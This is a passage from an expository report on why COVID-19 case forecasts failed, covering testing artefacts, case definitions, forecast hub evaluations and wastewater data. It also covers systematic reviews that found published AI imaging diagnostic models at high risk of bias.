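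A model fitted in one country can also give wrong forecasts in another where the ascertainment rate is steady but different. Suppose that country A finds 40% of its infections, country B finds 10%, and both report 1,000 cases a day. A then has 2,500 new infections a day and B has 10,000. If 1% of infected people need a hospital bed, A admits 25 people a day and B admits 100. In A, 2.5% of reported cases go to hospital, so a model fitted there would forecast 25 admissions a day in B, a quarter of the true number. A similar error affects models that track how many people have already been infected. If B has 5 million people, a fifth of them would have been infected after 100 such days, but the model would estimate a twentieth and forecast continued growth for too long.

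### False positives in mass testing

The number of false positives is the number of uninfected people tested multiplied by one minus the specificity. Suppose a country tests 100,000 people, 0.5% of whom are infected, with a test that has 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity. The test finds 400 of the 500 infected people and wrongly flags about 500 of the 99,500 others, so more than half of the roughly 900 reported cases are false positives.

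If prevalence then falls to 0.05%, the test detects 40 infected people and still gives about 500 false positives. Infections have fallen by 90% but reported cases by only 40%, so a model fitted to the counts would forecast a slow decline. Doubling the number of tests would add about 500 more false positives even if the epidemic did not change.

For this reason, *Should Asymptomatic and Low-Risk Individuals be Tested for SARS-CoV-2?* advised governments against mass testing of low-risk people until a test with very high specificity became available. The size of the problem depends heavily on specificity, as the next table shows for the same 100,000 tests and 80% sensitivity.

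| Specificity | False positives | Share of positives that are false, 0.5% infected | Share of positives that are false, 0.05% infected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.5% | about 500 | 55% | 93% |
| 99.9% | about 100 | 20% | 71% |
| 99.95% | about 50 | 11% | 56% |
| 99.995% | about 5 | 1% | 11% |

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) tested people in private households whether or not they had symptoms, so its results are a good check on RT-PCR's false-positive rate. In its *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Infection Survey pilot* (2020), 53 people tested positive from 119,853 swabs taken over six weeks. Even if all 53 were uninfected, the false-positive rate would have been about 0.04%, less than a tenth of the 0.5% in the example. In a November bulletin, ONS (2020) put the rate at under 0.005%, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table.

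For RT-PCR, false positives were usually a negligible problem, and false negatives mattered more. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) measured a positivity rate of 1.42% in England in early November. When it allowed for a sensitivity of 85% to 95% and a specificity of 98.5% to 100%, the estimate rose to 1.56%. With a sensitivity of 45% to 75%, which ONS thought unlikely, the estimate rose to 2.36%.

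However, a test's specificity can change. That same month, a laboratory in Milton Keynes began to produce an abnormal number of positives in which only one viral gene was detected. Such results normally make up under 5% of positives. The pattern fitted reports of contaminated chemicals at the laboratory, and the ONS removed these results from its estimates. A national count that included them would have shown a sudden rise in one region for a few days.

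Rapid antigen tests are somewhat less specific. *Lateral flow device specificity in phase 4 (post-marketing) surveillance* reports 38,270 positives among 1.7 million rapid tests at British sites for people without symptoms. Two-thirds of the positives had a PCR test within five days, and PCR confirmed 93.7% of those. If the same share of the remaining positives were correct, about 0.14% of all the tests gave a false positive. That matters little when 2% of people test positive, as they did then. If only 1 in 2,000 people were infected, 100,000 tests would give about 140 false positives and at most 50 true ones. False positives can therefore distort a forecast when a country screens very many healthy people at low prevalence, especially with unconfirmed rapid tests. They have little effect on counts from patients with symptoms during a wave.

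### China's epidemic curve under one definition

The ascertainment rate, or share of infections detected, had a much larger effect on the counts. Tsang and colleagues estimated how much of the growth in China's reported cases in January 2020 came from changes in the case definition. They fitted a model of exponential growth followed by decline to cases by date of first symptoms, with separate growth rates for Wuhan, the rest of Hubei and the rest of China. The model allowed each new definition to multiply the ascertainment rate, and allowed the growth rate to change on 23 January, when the Wuhan lockdown began. Because a new definition also picks up people who fell ill before it was introduced, they let each change affect cases with first symptoms up to ten days earlier.

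A modelling team estimated that the share of infections confirmed as cases rose 7.1-fold from the first version of China's case definition to the second (95% interval 4.8 to 10.9), 2.8-fold from the second to the fourth, and 4.2-fold from the fourth to the fifth. Together, these increases made the fifth version about 80 times as sensitive as the first. China had confirmed 55,508 cases by 20 February. The team estimated that it would have confirmed about 232,000 (161,000 to 359,000) if the fifth version had applied from the start and there had been enough tests. The gap was proportionally widest at the beginning. China's records contain 114 confirmed cases in Wuhan with symptoms by 1 January, compared with the model estimate of about 11,000.

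The next table shows the effect on growth before the lockdown.

| | Wuhan | Rest of Hubei | Rest of China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily growth rate, definitions ignored | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Daily growth rate, adjusted | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Doubling time in days, definitions ignored | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Doubling time in days, adjusted | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Better detection accounted for nearly half of the apparent growth rate in each region. Starting from 1,000 cases in Wuhan, four weeks of growth at the unadjusted rate would give about 67,000 cases a day, compared with about 9,400 at the rate adjusted for detection. The same adjustment lowers the estimated reproduction number from 2.8–3.5 to 1.8–2.0.

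The exact multipliers are less certain than the direction of the effect. Testing capacity was growing while the definitions changed, so the two effects are hard to separate. Tsang and colleagues also assumed that each change had the same effect everywhere, although the fifth version let doctors diagnose without a laboratory test only in Hubei. But *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China*, which uses a different model of the epidemic, reaches a similar result. It estimates that China reported about 3.5% of its cases before 19 January and 36.6% afterwards, a tenfold rise that begins the day after the second definition took effect. Both estimates use the official counts, so they aren't fully independent.

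In February, Hubei suddenly added thousands of clinically diagnosed patients to its case count, and forecasters had to decide how to handle those days. *Survival-Convolution Models for Predicting COVID-19 Cases and Assessing Effects of Mitigation Strategies* used data up to 4 February to forecast 58,415 cases in China by 10 May, with an interval from 42,516 to 133,083. The official total was 82,901, including 19,198 cases reported on 12 and 13 February. Without those two days, the total is a little over 60,000, which is much closer to the forecast. However, the excluded patients presumably fell ill at some point too, and leaving them out means the forecast covers only laboratory-confirmed cases. According to *Control strategies against COVID-19 in China*, earlier models had usually used only data from before 13 February. Its own model represents reporting explicitly, and its developers set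 the reporting parameter for Wuhan to 1 by hand on that day, which let them use data up to mid-March.

### Countries that count people, tests or samples

Adding the number of tests to a model is a natural way to correct for testing, but differences in how countries count tests complicate it. Hasell, Mathieu and colleagues (2020), in *A cross-country database of COVID-19 testing*, collected official figures for the website Our World in Data because no international authority was doing so. By 31 August 2020 they had data for 94 countries, which together had 69% of the world's population. Some governments reported people tested, others reported tests performed or samples tested, and some didn't make the unit clear. Some also included tests with pending results.

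The positivity rate, the share of tests that are positive, depends on whether a country counts the people or the samples it tests. If a country takes two samples from each of 1,000 people and confirms 100 cases, its positivity rate is 10% by people and 5% by samples. If two such countries use different units, one will seem to have twice as much disease per test as the other.

Countries also correct their testing totals all at once. Poland subtracted 236,927 samples from its total on 8 August 2020, and Malaysia added 126,964 people to its total on 15 May. A model that used the daily change would have been given a negative number of tests for Poland that day. Hasell and colleagues publish a seven-day average to smooth out small revisions, but it can't smooth out one that large.

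Even clean testing figures are a limited guide to ascertainment, the share of infections that a country confirms. The number of tests is an upper limit on the number of confirmed cases, and a high positivity rate suggests that a country is missing many infections. But Hasell and colleagues report that when other researchers compared their own estimates of ascertainment with tests per case from this database, the rank correlation was only 0.16, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The relationship was visible mainly between 10 and 35 tests per case. Tests per case takes no account of whom a country tests, and Suthar and colleagues found that national rules on this differed. They also report that the case definition alone can change the count. During the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003, the Netherlands counted nine suspected cases and no probable ones under its own definitions, but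 would have counted 21 suspected and two probable under the latest WHO definition.

### The American and European forecast hubs

The best evidence on how case forecasts performed comes from two projects that collected them before the outcome was known. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub gathered weekly forecasts from dozens of teams for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The European hub did the same for 32 countries with funding from the EU's disease agency. Each team gave a central estimate and a range of possible values, so the organisers could check whether the ranges were well calibrated. Well-calibrated 95% intervals contain the reported number 95% of the time.

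The hubs scored forecasts with the weighted interval score, which gets worse when the intervals are wide and when the reported number falls outside them. They calculated a relative score by dividing it by the score of a baseline that repeats the latest count for the next four weeks, with some uncertainty around it. A relative score below 1 means a model beat this baseline.

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly US cases from July 2020 to December 2021 against a baseline that never predicts a change. Only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 beat it for the country as a whole. Most teams were also overconfident, with some 95% intervals containing the reported number as little as 23% of the time. The baseline did better than most teams even when cases were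 rising or falling, because its intervals were wider.

The forecasts were worst when people most needed them. Coverage for states fell below 50% at the start of the winter wave of 2020, even in the hub's combined forecast for one week ahead. Teams most often predicted an increase for weeks when the epidemic was peaking. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In its last set, posted as the Omicron variant spread, the reported number of cases was outside the 95% interval for most locations at every horizon.

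Death forecasts did better than case forecasts. Lopez and colleagues note that most American teams beat the baseline on deaths. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023) compared case and death forecasts directly for the year from March 2021 in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*. The table gives the median relative score of the European hub's combined forecast.

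| | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Deaths | 0.69 | 0.76 |

At one week, case forecasts improved on the baseline slightly more than death forecasts did, but they lost most of that advantage by the fourth week. An infected person typically passes the virus on in less than a week, so Sherratt and colleagues reason that a case forecast beyond two weeks holds only if both transmission and detection stay stable. Deaths follow infections after delays of varying length, which smooths out sudden changes, and countries revise death counts less often than case counts. Reported cases also give forecasters an early signal of deaths. The American death forecasts therefore relied on the same imperfect counts, but a model can learn the recent ratio of deaths to cases, and that ratio has to hold for only a few weeks.

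### Testing, behaviour and new variants

Better testing would not have prevented some of the failure, because a new variant or a change in how much people meet alters the number of infections itself. Only three of the 26 American models assumed that social distancing and other behaviour would change during the forecast period. In Germany and Poland, restrictions were fairly stable in early 2021, and many models beat a simple baseline. But according to *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, the rebound in cases that the Alpha variant caused in March was hard to predict.

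Lopez and colleagues tested whether bad data affected their results. They removed weeks that states had later revised and, in a separate check, the roughly 3% of weeks with outlying counts. The results hardly changed, so sudden corrections are unlikely to explain the poor scores. A gradual change in the share of infections that get counted could still have played a part, because it produces no outliers. Lopez and colleagues mention laboratory capacity and home tests, whose results are often missing from official counts, as possible influences on the forecasts.

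Neither evaluation measured the ascertainment rate, so nobody can say exactly how much of the forecast error came from testing. Testing was probably the larger source of error in January 2020, when detection in China rose roughly tenfold within days. By the time of the Delta and Omicron waves, most rich countries had ample tests, and real changes in transmission probably caused most of the error.

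A household survey like the British one measures infections independently of reported cases, so it can show whether a rise in cases comes from a change in testing or a growing epidemic. If reported cases double while the share of people infected in the survey stays constant, testing has changed. Such surveys are expensive, and participation can be low. By late November 2020, ONS had invited 908,124 English households to its expanded survey, and only 12% had provided a swab.

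### Combining models and estimating ascertainment

The hubs dealt with unreliable forecasts mainly by combining them. The European combined forecast scored better than 83% of individual case forecasts and 91% of death forecasts. Combining models by their median worked better than using their mean, because a few extreme forecasts can badly distort a mean. For deaths one week ahead, the median scored 0.61 relative to a baseline that forecasts no change, while the mean scored 1.81. Lower scores are better, and a score above 1 is worse than the baseline.

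Combining forecasts works when the models make different errors. If all of them are trained on the same case count, and half the growth in that count comes from new test kits, their median will contain that error too. A combination also isn't always the best forecast. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found that combined forecasts did well in late 2020 but did not clearly outperform single models. *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health* calls combination the gold standard for its consistency, but also cites a US comparison of West Nile virus forecasts in which a historical average beat most models and their combination.

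A model can instead estimate the ascertainment rate along with the number of infections, but case counts alone can't determine both. A count of 2,000 cases fits 10,000 infections at 20% ascertainment just as well as 40,000 at 5%. The modeller needs outside information, such as a random survey or the dates on which case definitions changed, which Tsang and colleagues used.

Forecasts could also account for the number of tests. *Correcting the reproduction number for time-varying tests*, a study of French data, considers what happens if cases stay constant while tests rise. The usual reproduction number stays at 1, but a corrected index falls below 1 because a smaller share of tests is positive. This correction is sensible if the extra tests go to people similar to those already being tested. If a country has just started testing people without symptoms, the positivity rate can fall even while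 infections are growing, and the correction will go too far.

*Estimating epidemiologic dynamics from cross-sectional viral load distributions* describes a way to estimate epidemic growth without case counts, using the amount of virus in swabs from a random sample of people. In a growing epidemic, a larger share of infected people caught the virus recently, which changes the mix of high and low viral loads. Researchers can therefore estimate the growth rate from one sample, whatever the testing policy was the month before, but the sample must be random.

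### Deaths, hospital admissions and sewage

Forecasters can also predict deaths instead of cases. Deaths are harder to miss than infections, but they come later, and countries define them differently. According to *Biases in COVID-19 Case and Death Definitions*, China reported six COVID-19 deaths and about 96,000 cases in the two years to April 2022, while the United States reported about 979,000 deaths and 81.6 million cases. That is one death per 16,000 cases in China and one per 83 in the United States. China's strict controls can explain its low case count, but hardly its low ratio of deaths to cases. Screening that finds many mild infections would explain some of the difference, and a narrow definition of a COVID-19 death probably explains much of the rest.

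Hospital admissions come earlier than deaths and depend less on who gets tested. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* describes how England combined several models to project admissions, bed occupancy and deaths, and the US hub now forecasts admissions. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), a forecasting model written by an AI system scored 26 on average over the 2024/25 season, while the hub's combined forecast scored 29 (lower is better). The same admissions data could therefore support better forecasts than the hub's, although a better score doesn't mean that the forecasts catch turning points.

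Turning points remain difficult to forecast. *EpiEvolve* (2026) describes language-model agents that sort each American state's upcoming trend in hospital admissions into one of five classes and adjust to their errors as new data arrive. They chose the correct class about 63% of the time on data from June 2021 to December 2022. Accuracy could be lower in a new epidemic, since the model's training data may have included accounts of those waves. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) evaluates 28-day forecasts made in real time. They mostly got worse at longer horizons, as in the hubs, but their intervals were too wide, whereas those of the American case forecasts were far too narrow. Intervals that are too wide are safer for a hospital planning its beds than ones that are too narrow, but very wide intervals are of little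 use.

Laboratories can measure the virus in sewage at a treatment plant, including virus shed by infected people who have no symptoms or never get tested. In *Wastewater Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Veneto Region, Italy*, virus levels in sewage peaked on average 5.2 days before reported cases and about four days before hospital admissions. *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany* cites a review that found lead times of up to 14 days over case reports.

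The amount of virus in sewage is a noisy signal and doesn't translate directly into a number of infected people. Rain dilutes the virus, and people may shed different amounts with different variants. Forecasters therefore use sewage mainly for its trend. *The impact of signal variability on COVID-19 epidemic growth rate estimation* compared growth rates estimated from sewage with those from hospital admissions of people living in the same catchments, and found a similar number of waves in both.

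In *Association between SARS-CoV-2 in wastewater and COVID-19 hospitalizations* (2025), Mustapha, Choi and colleagues at the drug company Pfizer note that testing of mild cases has declined and that fewer jurisdictions still report national COVID-19 hospitalisation rates. Sewage data become more useful as other counts disappear, but forecasters need hospital figures to work out how many admissions a given rise in the sewage signal means.

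## What the systematic reviews of published models found

Few people tested the published diagnostic models on new patients, so much of the evidence on the field as a whole comes from systematic reviews. In these, researchers fix their search terms and criteria beforehand, collect every paper that fits and appraise them all in the same way. Two groups reviewed COVID-19 models this way and found none they could recommend for diagnosis from images. Other reviewers collected the accuracy figures from similar papers and concluded in favour of the technology.

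### From 2,212 papers to 62

Roberts and colleagues searched for papers and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that described a machine-learning model for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212 papers, kept 415 after screening titles and abstracts, and kept 62 after further screening. In the published review (2021), they conclude that none of the models has potential clinical use. The detailed counts below come from the earlier preprint, which covers 61 papers.

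In the preprint, Roberts and colleagues report that 258 of the 319 papers they found relevant on a full reading failed a check on documentation. For neural networks, they used CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, and excluded every paper that missed any of eight items they considered essential for reproducing a model. For older methods, they used the Radiomic Quality Score. (In radiomics, researchers design measurements, such as the texture of a patch of lung, and feed them into a simpler statistical model.) To pass, a paper needed only 6 of the score's 36 points and a description of its data.

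Of 254 papers on neural networks, 37 (15%) passed CLAIM, and of 68 papers on older methods, 24 (35%) passed. Three papers used both. Among the neural network papers that failed, 61% didn't explain how the developers had chosen the final model, 58% didn't describe how they had prepared the images, and 49% left out details of the training. The missing explanation of model choice is the most worrying, because the developers may have picked the model that did best on the test images.

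### PROBAST ratings

The team then rated the 61 papers with PROBAST, the Prediction model Risk Of Bias Assessment Tool. It has about 20 questions in four domains, and reviewers rate the risk of bias in each domain as low, high or unclear. A study is rated low risk overall only if all four domains are rated low risk.

| Domain | What the reviewers judge | Low risk | Unclear or high risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
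| Participants | Whether the patients resemble those the model is meant for | 6 | 55 (45 high) |
| Predictors | Whether the inputs are well defined and measured without knowing the diagnosis | 19 | 42 (4 high) |
| Outcome | Whether the diagnosis used as the label is sound | 24 | 37 (11 high) |
| Analysis | Whether the sample is large enough and the testing adequate | 10 | 51 (mostly high) |

Of the 61 papers, 54 had at least one domain at high risk of bias, and the other seven each had at least one domain where the risk was unclear.

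By the preprint's count, the participants domain had the most ratings of high risk of bias. Sixteen of the 61 papers used X-rays of young children from Guangzhou as their comparison group, often without mentioning the patients' ages. Others took patients from public collections in which nobody could confirm the diagnoses, or used part of a dataset without explaining which images they had left out.

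Only 13 of the 61 papers reported an external validation, and one of those 13 had tested its model on images from its own training data. Of the 37 neural-network papers, 23 gave no confidence intervals. The intervals matter because test sets were small. Only six of the 32 diagnostic models with clear figures had been tested on more than 1,000 images. If a model finds 48 of 50 infected patients, its sensitivity is 96%, but the confidence interval runs from about 86% to 99%.

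Thirteen papers came with public code, and seven of these included the trained weights. An outside hospital testing one of the other models would have had to rebuild it or ask the developers for a copy.

Roberts and colleagues also point out that when many groups compete on the same public images, the best published score is partly luck, a problem no single paper can avoid by being careful. Suppose 200 teams each build a model that is right 90% of the time and test it on 100 images. If their errors are independent, the best of the 200 will most likely score 97% or more, even though its developers made no mistake and it is no better than the other models.

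### The 75 imaging models in the BMJ review

Wynants and colleagues reviewed COVID-19 prediction models of all kinds, whether based on images, symptoms or blood tests, in a paper the BMJ first published in April 2020. They didn't exclude papers for poor documentation, but rated a model "unclear" on any point the paper didn't describe well enough to judge.

The third update by Wynants and colleagues, with a search up to 1 July 2020, covers 232 models from 169 studies. Seventy-five of the models diagnosed COVID-19 from images. (The count is given as 77 in one place, and it includes a model that used pictures of cough sounds.) Reported AUCs for the imaging models ranged from 0.70 to more than 0.99. Wynants and colleagues rated 226 of the 232 models at high risk of bias and the other six at unclear risk.

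For the imaging models, the main reason was the choice of patients. In 73%, the study design was inappropriate or unclear. Many models came from case-control studies, in which researchers collect infected and uninfected people separately and decide how many of each to include. This makes the task easier than it is in a hospital, because researchers can pair obvious cases with people nobody would have suspected of having COVID-19. In 52% of the imaging models, the reviewers couldn't tell whether the uninfected people came from the group a doctor would want to test. In 24%, the developers hadn't defined or determined the diagnosis in the same way for everyone. In the review's first update, in April 2020, Wynants and colleagues also criticized imaging studies for not reporting clearly how people had marked regions of interest in the images.

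Only one imaging model had a calibration plot, and that model looked well calibrated on external data. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed ones, so about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk of COVID-19 are infected. A model can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example by giving every infected patient a risk of 20% and everybody else 10%. A doctor who relied on those risks could send infected patients home.

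The April 2020 update mentions a Chinese CT model that was already running in 16 hospitals. Its developers reported a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 92%, but the reviewers rated it at high risk of bias for participants, outcome and analysis.

The final update dropped diagnostic models because tests had become widely available. Its abstract still lists 75 imaging models, the same number as in the third update, so the group never rated imaging models that appeared after 1 July 2020.

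### Reviews that summarise reported accuracy

Reviews that mainly collect published accuracy figures are much more positive. *Application of artificial intelligence in diagnosing COVID-19 disease symptoms on chest X-rays* (Kufel, Bargieł and colleagues, 2022) covers six studies from a January 2022 search of three databases. Their reported sensitivity ranged from 73% to 100%, specificity from 79% to 99.9% and accuracy from 76% to 99.8%.

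Kufel and colleagues' selection had one strength. They accepted a study only if its developers had used images from a centre where at least one developer worked, which excludes models built entirely from downloaded collections. But in one of the six accepted studies, those images made up under 12% of the data, and another took its healthy patients from earlier years. The methods describe no tool for rating bias. The review also accepted only studies that reported measures such as accuracy and sensitivity, but this does not show whether the figures are right. Kufel and colleagues cautiously conclude that models should reach high sensitivity and specificity and give repeatable results.

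*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Chest X-ray for the Diagnosis of COVID-19* (Tzeng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) pooled the results of nine studies with 39,603 people and found a sensitivity of 94.7%, a specificity of 96.1% and an AUC of 0.98. It reported "overwhelming evidence" that AI-based chest X-rays are a useful diagnostic tool.

It is hard to believe that those figures would hold for patients in general. Human readers identified 73% of infections in Cochrane's pooled X-ray studies. Most infected people in the Qatari clinics had a normal X-ray, so a program could find 94.7% of infections there only by detecting the disease in lungs that look clear to a radiologist.

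Tzeng and colleagues did assess bias, with a tool for diagnostic studies called QUADAS-2, and rated about 90% of the material as low risk. But seven of their nine studies were case-control studies, and one of QUADAS-2's questions is whether the researchers avoided that design. The published table allows a comparison that the review doesn't make:

| Study design, as the review classifies it | Studies | Mean sensitivity | Mean specificity |
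| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case-control | 7 | 98% | 97% |
| Retrospective | 2 | 83% | 93% |

Of the nine studies, the two retrospective ones have the lowest sensitivities and specificities. Two studies are too few to prove that the design caused the gap, but it is in the expected direction.

The review's argument about external validation is weaker still. Only two of the nine studies tested their model on external data. Because these two averaged a sensitivity of 97.6%, compared with 94.2% for the rest, Tzeng and colleagues treat external testing as support for clinical use. The averages fit only one pair of studies in the table, those by Borkowski and by Ko. According to its title, Ko's paper describes a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from a single chest CT image, so it doesn't belong in a review of X-rays.

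More recent reviews still repeat the high figures. Dong and colleagues have doubts about how well models generalise, but they cite AUCs of up to 0.95 and sensitivity and specificity above 90% for COVID-19 imaging, and see broad prospects for the technology. They don't formally rate the studies behind these figures. A reader who remembers only the numbers would get the same impression Roberts and colleagues tried to correct four years earlier.

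### Why pooling doesn't remove the bias

A meta-analysis averages the results of several studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This works well against chance. Each study's result is the true value plus a random error, and random errors in different directions cancel out. But if the studies also share a systematic error, the result of study i is

measured value = true value + biasᵢ + random errorᵢ

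and the average over many studies approaches the true value plus the average bias. Adding studies shrinks only the last term.

Suppose a program's true sensitivity in a clinic is 70%, but every study tests it on obvious cases from hospitals and measures about 95%. One study with 100 infected patients gives a confidence interval of roughly 91% to 99%. Pooling 25 such studies narrows the interval to between 94% and 96%. The pooled estimate is still about 25 percentage points too high, but the narrower interval makes it look much more certain.

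Most of the faults in COVID-19 imaging studies raise the measured accuracy. These include comparing sick adults with healthy children, training on copies of the test images, and leaving out infected people with clear lungs. Other errors, such as random mistakes in the test labels, lower it, but they can't be relied on to cancel out the faults that raise it.

Tzeng and colleagues used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true accuracy differs between studies and widens the interval to allow for it. The wider interval accounts for disagreement between studies, but not for a fault they share. The studies did disagree, with p-values below 0.0001 in tests for equal sensitivity and equal specificity. A hospital can't use an average over such different studies to predict how a particular program will perform.

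Reviewers can pool only the studies at low risk of bias, or compare them with the rest. Cochrane partly does this by excluding studies with a circular reference standard. Both approaches are difficult for COVID-19 imaging models because neither Roberts and colleagues nor Wynants and colleagues found any studies at low risk.

### How well the critical reviews stand up

Roberts and colleagues excluded 258 of the 319 relevant papers for missing details and did not rate them for bias. These included papers in *Radiology*, *Cell* and *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*, which the team describes as high-quality. The reviewers looked only at the paper, even when its developers had posted code online that contained the missing detail. They say that exclusion is not a judgement on a model's quality.

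The public summary doesn't distinguish flawed models from poorly documented ones. According to the University of Cambridge's *Novel Coronavirus SARS-CoV-2* page, none of more than 300 models from 2020 is suitable for detecting or diagnosing COVID-19. The team showed that about 60 papers had serious or possibly serious flaws and that the others were too poorly documented to assess. An undocumented model may work, though it isn't fit for use in a hospital either.

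The BMJ review is some evidence that the excluded papers weren't much better than the ones the team rated, since it had no documentation check and still found no imaging model at low risk of bias. Its April 2020 table contains 27 imaging studies. The reviewers rated the choice of participants as high risk in 16, unclear in eight and low risk in three. One of the three was a CT model that Li and colleagues published in *Radiology*, which was also rated low risk for its outcome but high risk for its analysis. The two reviews aren't independent, however, because they used the same rating tool and covered some of the same papers.

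PROBAST suits neural networks poorly. One of its four domains covers whether researchers defined and measured the predictors properly, but a network learns its own predictors from the pixels. Roberts and colleagues therefore couldn't judge this domain in 38 of their 61 papers, and Wynants and colleagues rated it unclear for every diagnostic model that used images. A model needs a low-risk rating in all four domains to be rated low risk overall, so none of these models could have been, however good the study.

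In the April 2020 table, eight of the 27 imaging studies are rated at high risk of bias for analysis only because their developers didn't evaluate calibration. This too seems harsh when a program outputs only yes or no.

Neither objection changes the ratings much, and neither would move any study to low risk. All 27 studies are rated at high risk in some domain other than predictors. Without the calibration rule, one of the eight would move from high to unclear overall, and the other seven would stay at high risk because of their participants or their outcome.

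The sample-size rules are harder to defend. For models with a handful of inputs, a common rule is to have at least 10 or 20 patients with the disease for every variable. By the 20-patient rule, a network with 7 million weights would need 140 million infected people, about three times the number of cases confirmed worldwide by early November 2020. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may not predict whether a network memorises its training data. They instead rated the risk on that question as high for fewer than 500 COVID-19 images and low for more than 2,000.

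At the University of Washington, networks did better on external data after the team kept the same COVID-19 images and changed only the uninfected patients. A count of COVID-19 images does not reflect this change either.

### High risk of bias is not proof of failure

A PROBAST rating indicates how far a reader can trust the accuracy a study reports for its model. A model can still work even if its reported accuracy is untrustworthy. Wynants and colleagues write that performance in practice is probably lower than reported, which is a prediction about the average model.

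Their review includes five studies that tested CURB-65, an old pneumonia severity score that doesn't use imaging, on COVID-19 patients. The AUCs were 0.58, 0.74, 0.75, 0.84 and 0.88. The 0.84 came from a well-conducted study with an unclear risk of bias, and the other four studies were at high risk. So studies at high risk of bias found both better and worse results than the most trustworthy one. The patients came from different countries and the studies predicted different outcomes, which probably explains part of the spread.

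Most errors in the published results of diagnostic imaging models seem to be overestimates. COVID-Net CXR-2 and two of the commercial CT programs in Germany performed worse in independent tests than in their published results. These tests cover a small share of the published models, and testers may be more likely to choose models they already doubt. Nobody knows how most of the models in the two reviews would have performed on new patients.

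Neither review recommended that hospitals use any of the imaging models, because the studies didn't provide evidence that the models worked. Hospitals need that evidence before they buy a test, so the reviews didn't have to prove that the models fail.

### Whether later models were better

Roberts and colleagues ended their literature search on 3 October 2020, and Wynants and colleagues ended their search for diagnostic models three months earlier. The STOIC competition in France and the 2021 contest with images from RICORD and Valencia both came later, so the reviews can't show whether better-documented data led to better studies.

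The clearest measured improvement is in prognostic models, which predict patient outcomes such as death or admission to intensive care. The third update of the BMJ review rated 107 of them, none at low risk of bias. The final update, by Wynants and colleagues, searched up to 17 February 2021 and rated 606 new prognostic models and external validations. Of these, 29 (5%) were at low risk of bias, 32 were at unclear risk and 545 (90%) were at high risk.

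Of the 606 models reviewed, 29 were at low risk of bias. This is less progress than it appears, because 22 of the 29 are external validations from a single study of 411 patients at one British centre. Only seven of the 381 newly developed models were at low risk. The most common fault, found in 67% of the 606, was too small a sample.

Wynants and colleagues recommend eight prognostic models for further testing, but these provide little evidence about reading images. They rely on predictors such as age, other illnesses, blood tests and oxygen levels. Only one uses a chest image, and it needs only a person's judgement of whether the X-ray shows patches in the lungs. In the final update, models at low risk of bias had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.93 when first developed. External validations at low risk of bias had AUCs between 0.56 and 0.78. All of these are below the figures near 1.00 that were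 common in imaging papers.

Later reviews of prognosis models are less encouraging. *Artificial intelligence-driven prediction of COVID-19-related hospitalization and death* includes models published in 2022 and reports that all of them had either a high risk of bias or serious applicability problems, meaning that their patients or outcomes didn't match the intended use. *Prognosis of COVID-19 using Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a meta-analysis of models that use X-rays or CT, calls the reported performance adequate but lists problems with data curation, reproducibility and external validation that Roberts and colleagues had described in 2020.

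Two reviews of diagnosis from images, by Kufel and colleagues and by Tzeng and colleagues, included papers from after 2020, but neither tested whether study quality had improved over time. In Tzeng and colleagues' review, two of the nine studies (22%) were externally validated, compared with 13 of the 62 (21%) in Roberts and colleagues' review, which they cite. Six of the nine studies date from 2020, so the comparison is weak evidence about later work.

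Reviewers can now use PROBAST+AI, a version of the rating tool made for AI, to rate a model's development separately from its testing. A 2026 review, *Magnetic Resonance Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Prostate Cancer Biochemical Recurrence*, applied it to 28 studies of models that predict whether prostate cancer will return. For development, two studies were rated low risk, 10 high and 16 unclear. For testing, two were low, 13 high and 13 unclear. Models that read images can therefore get a low-risk rating under the newer tool, but most of these studies didn't, even though their developers weren't working in the first months of a pandemic.
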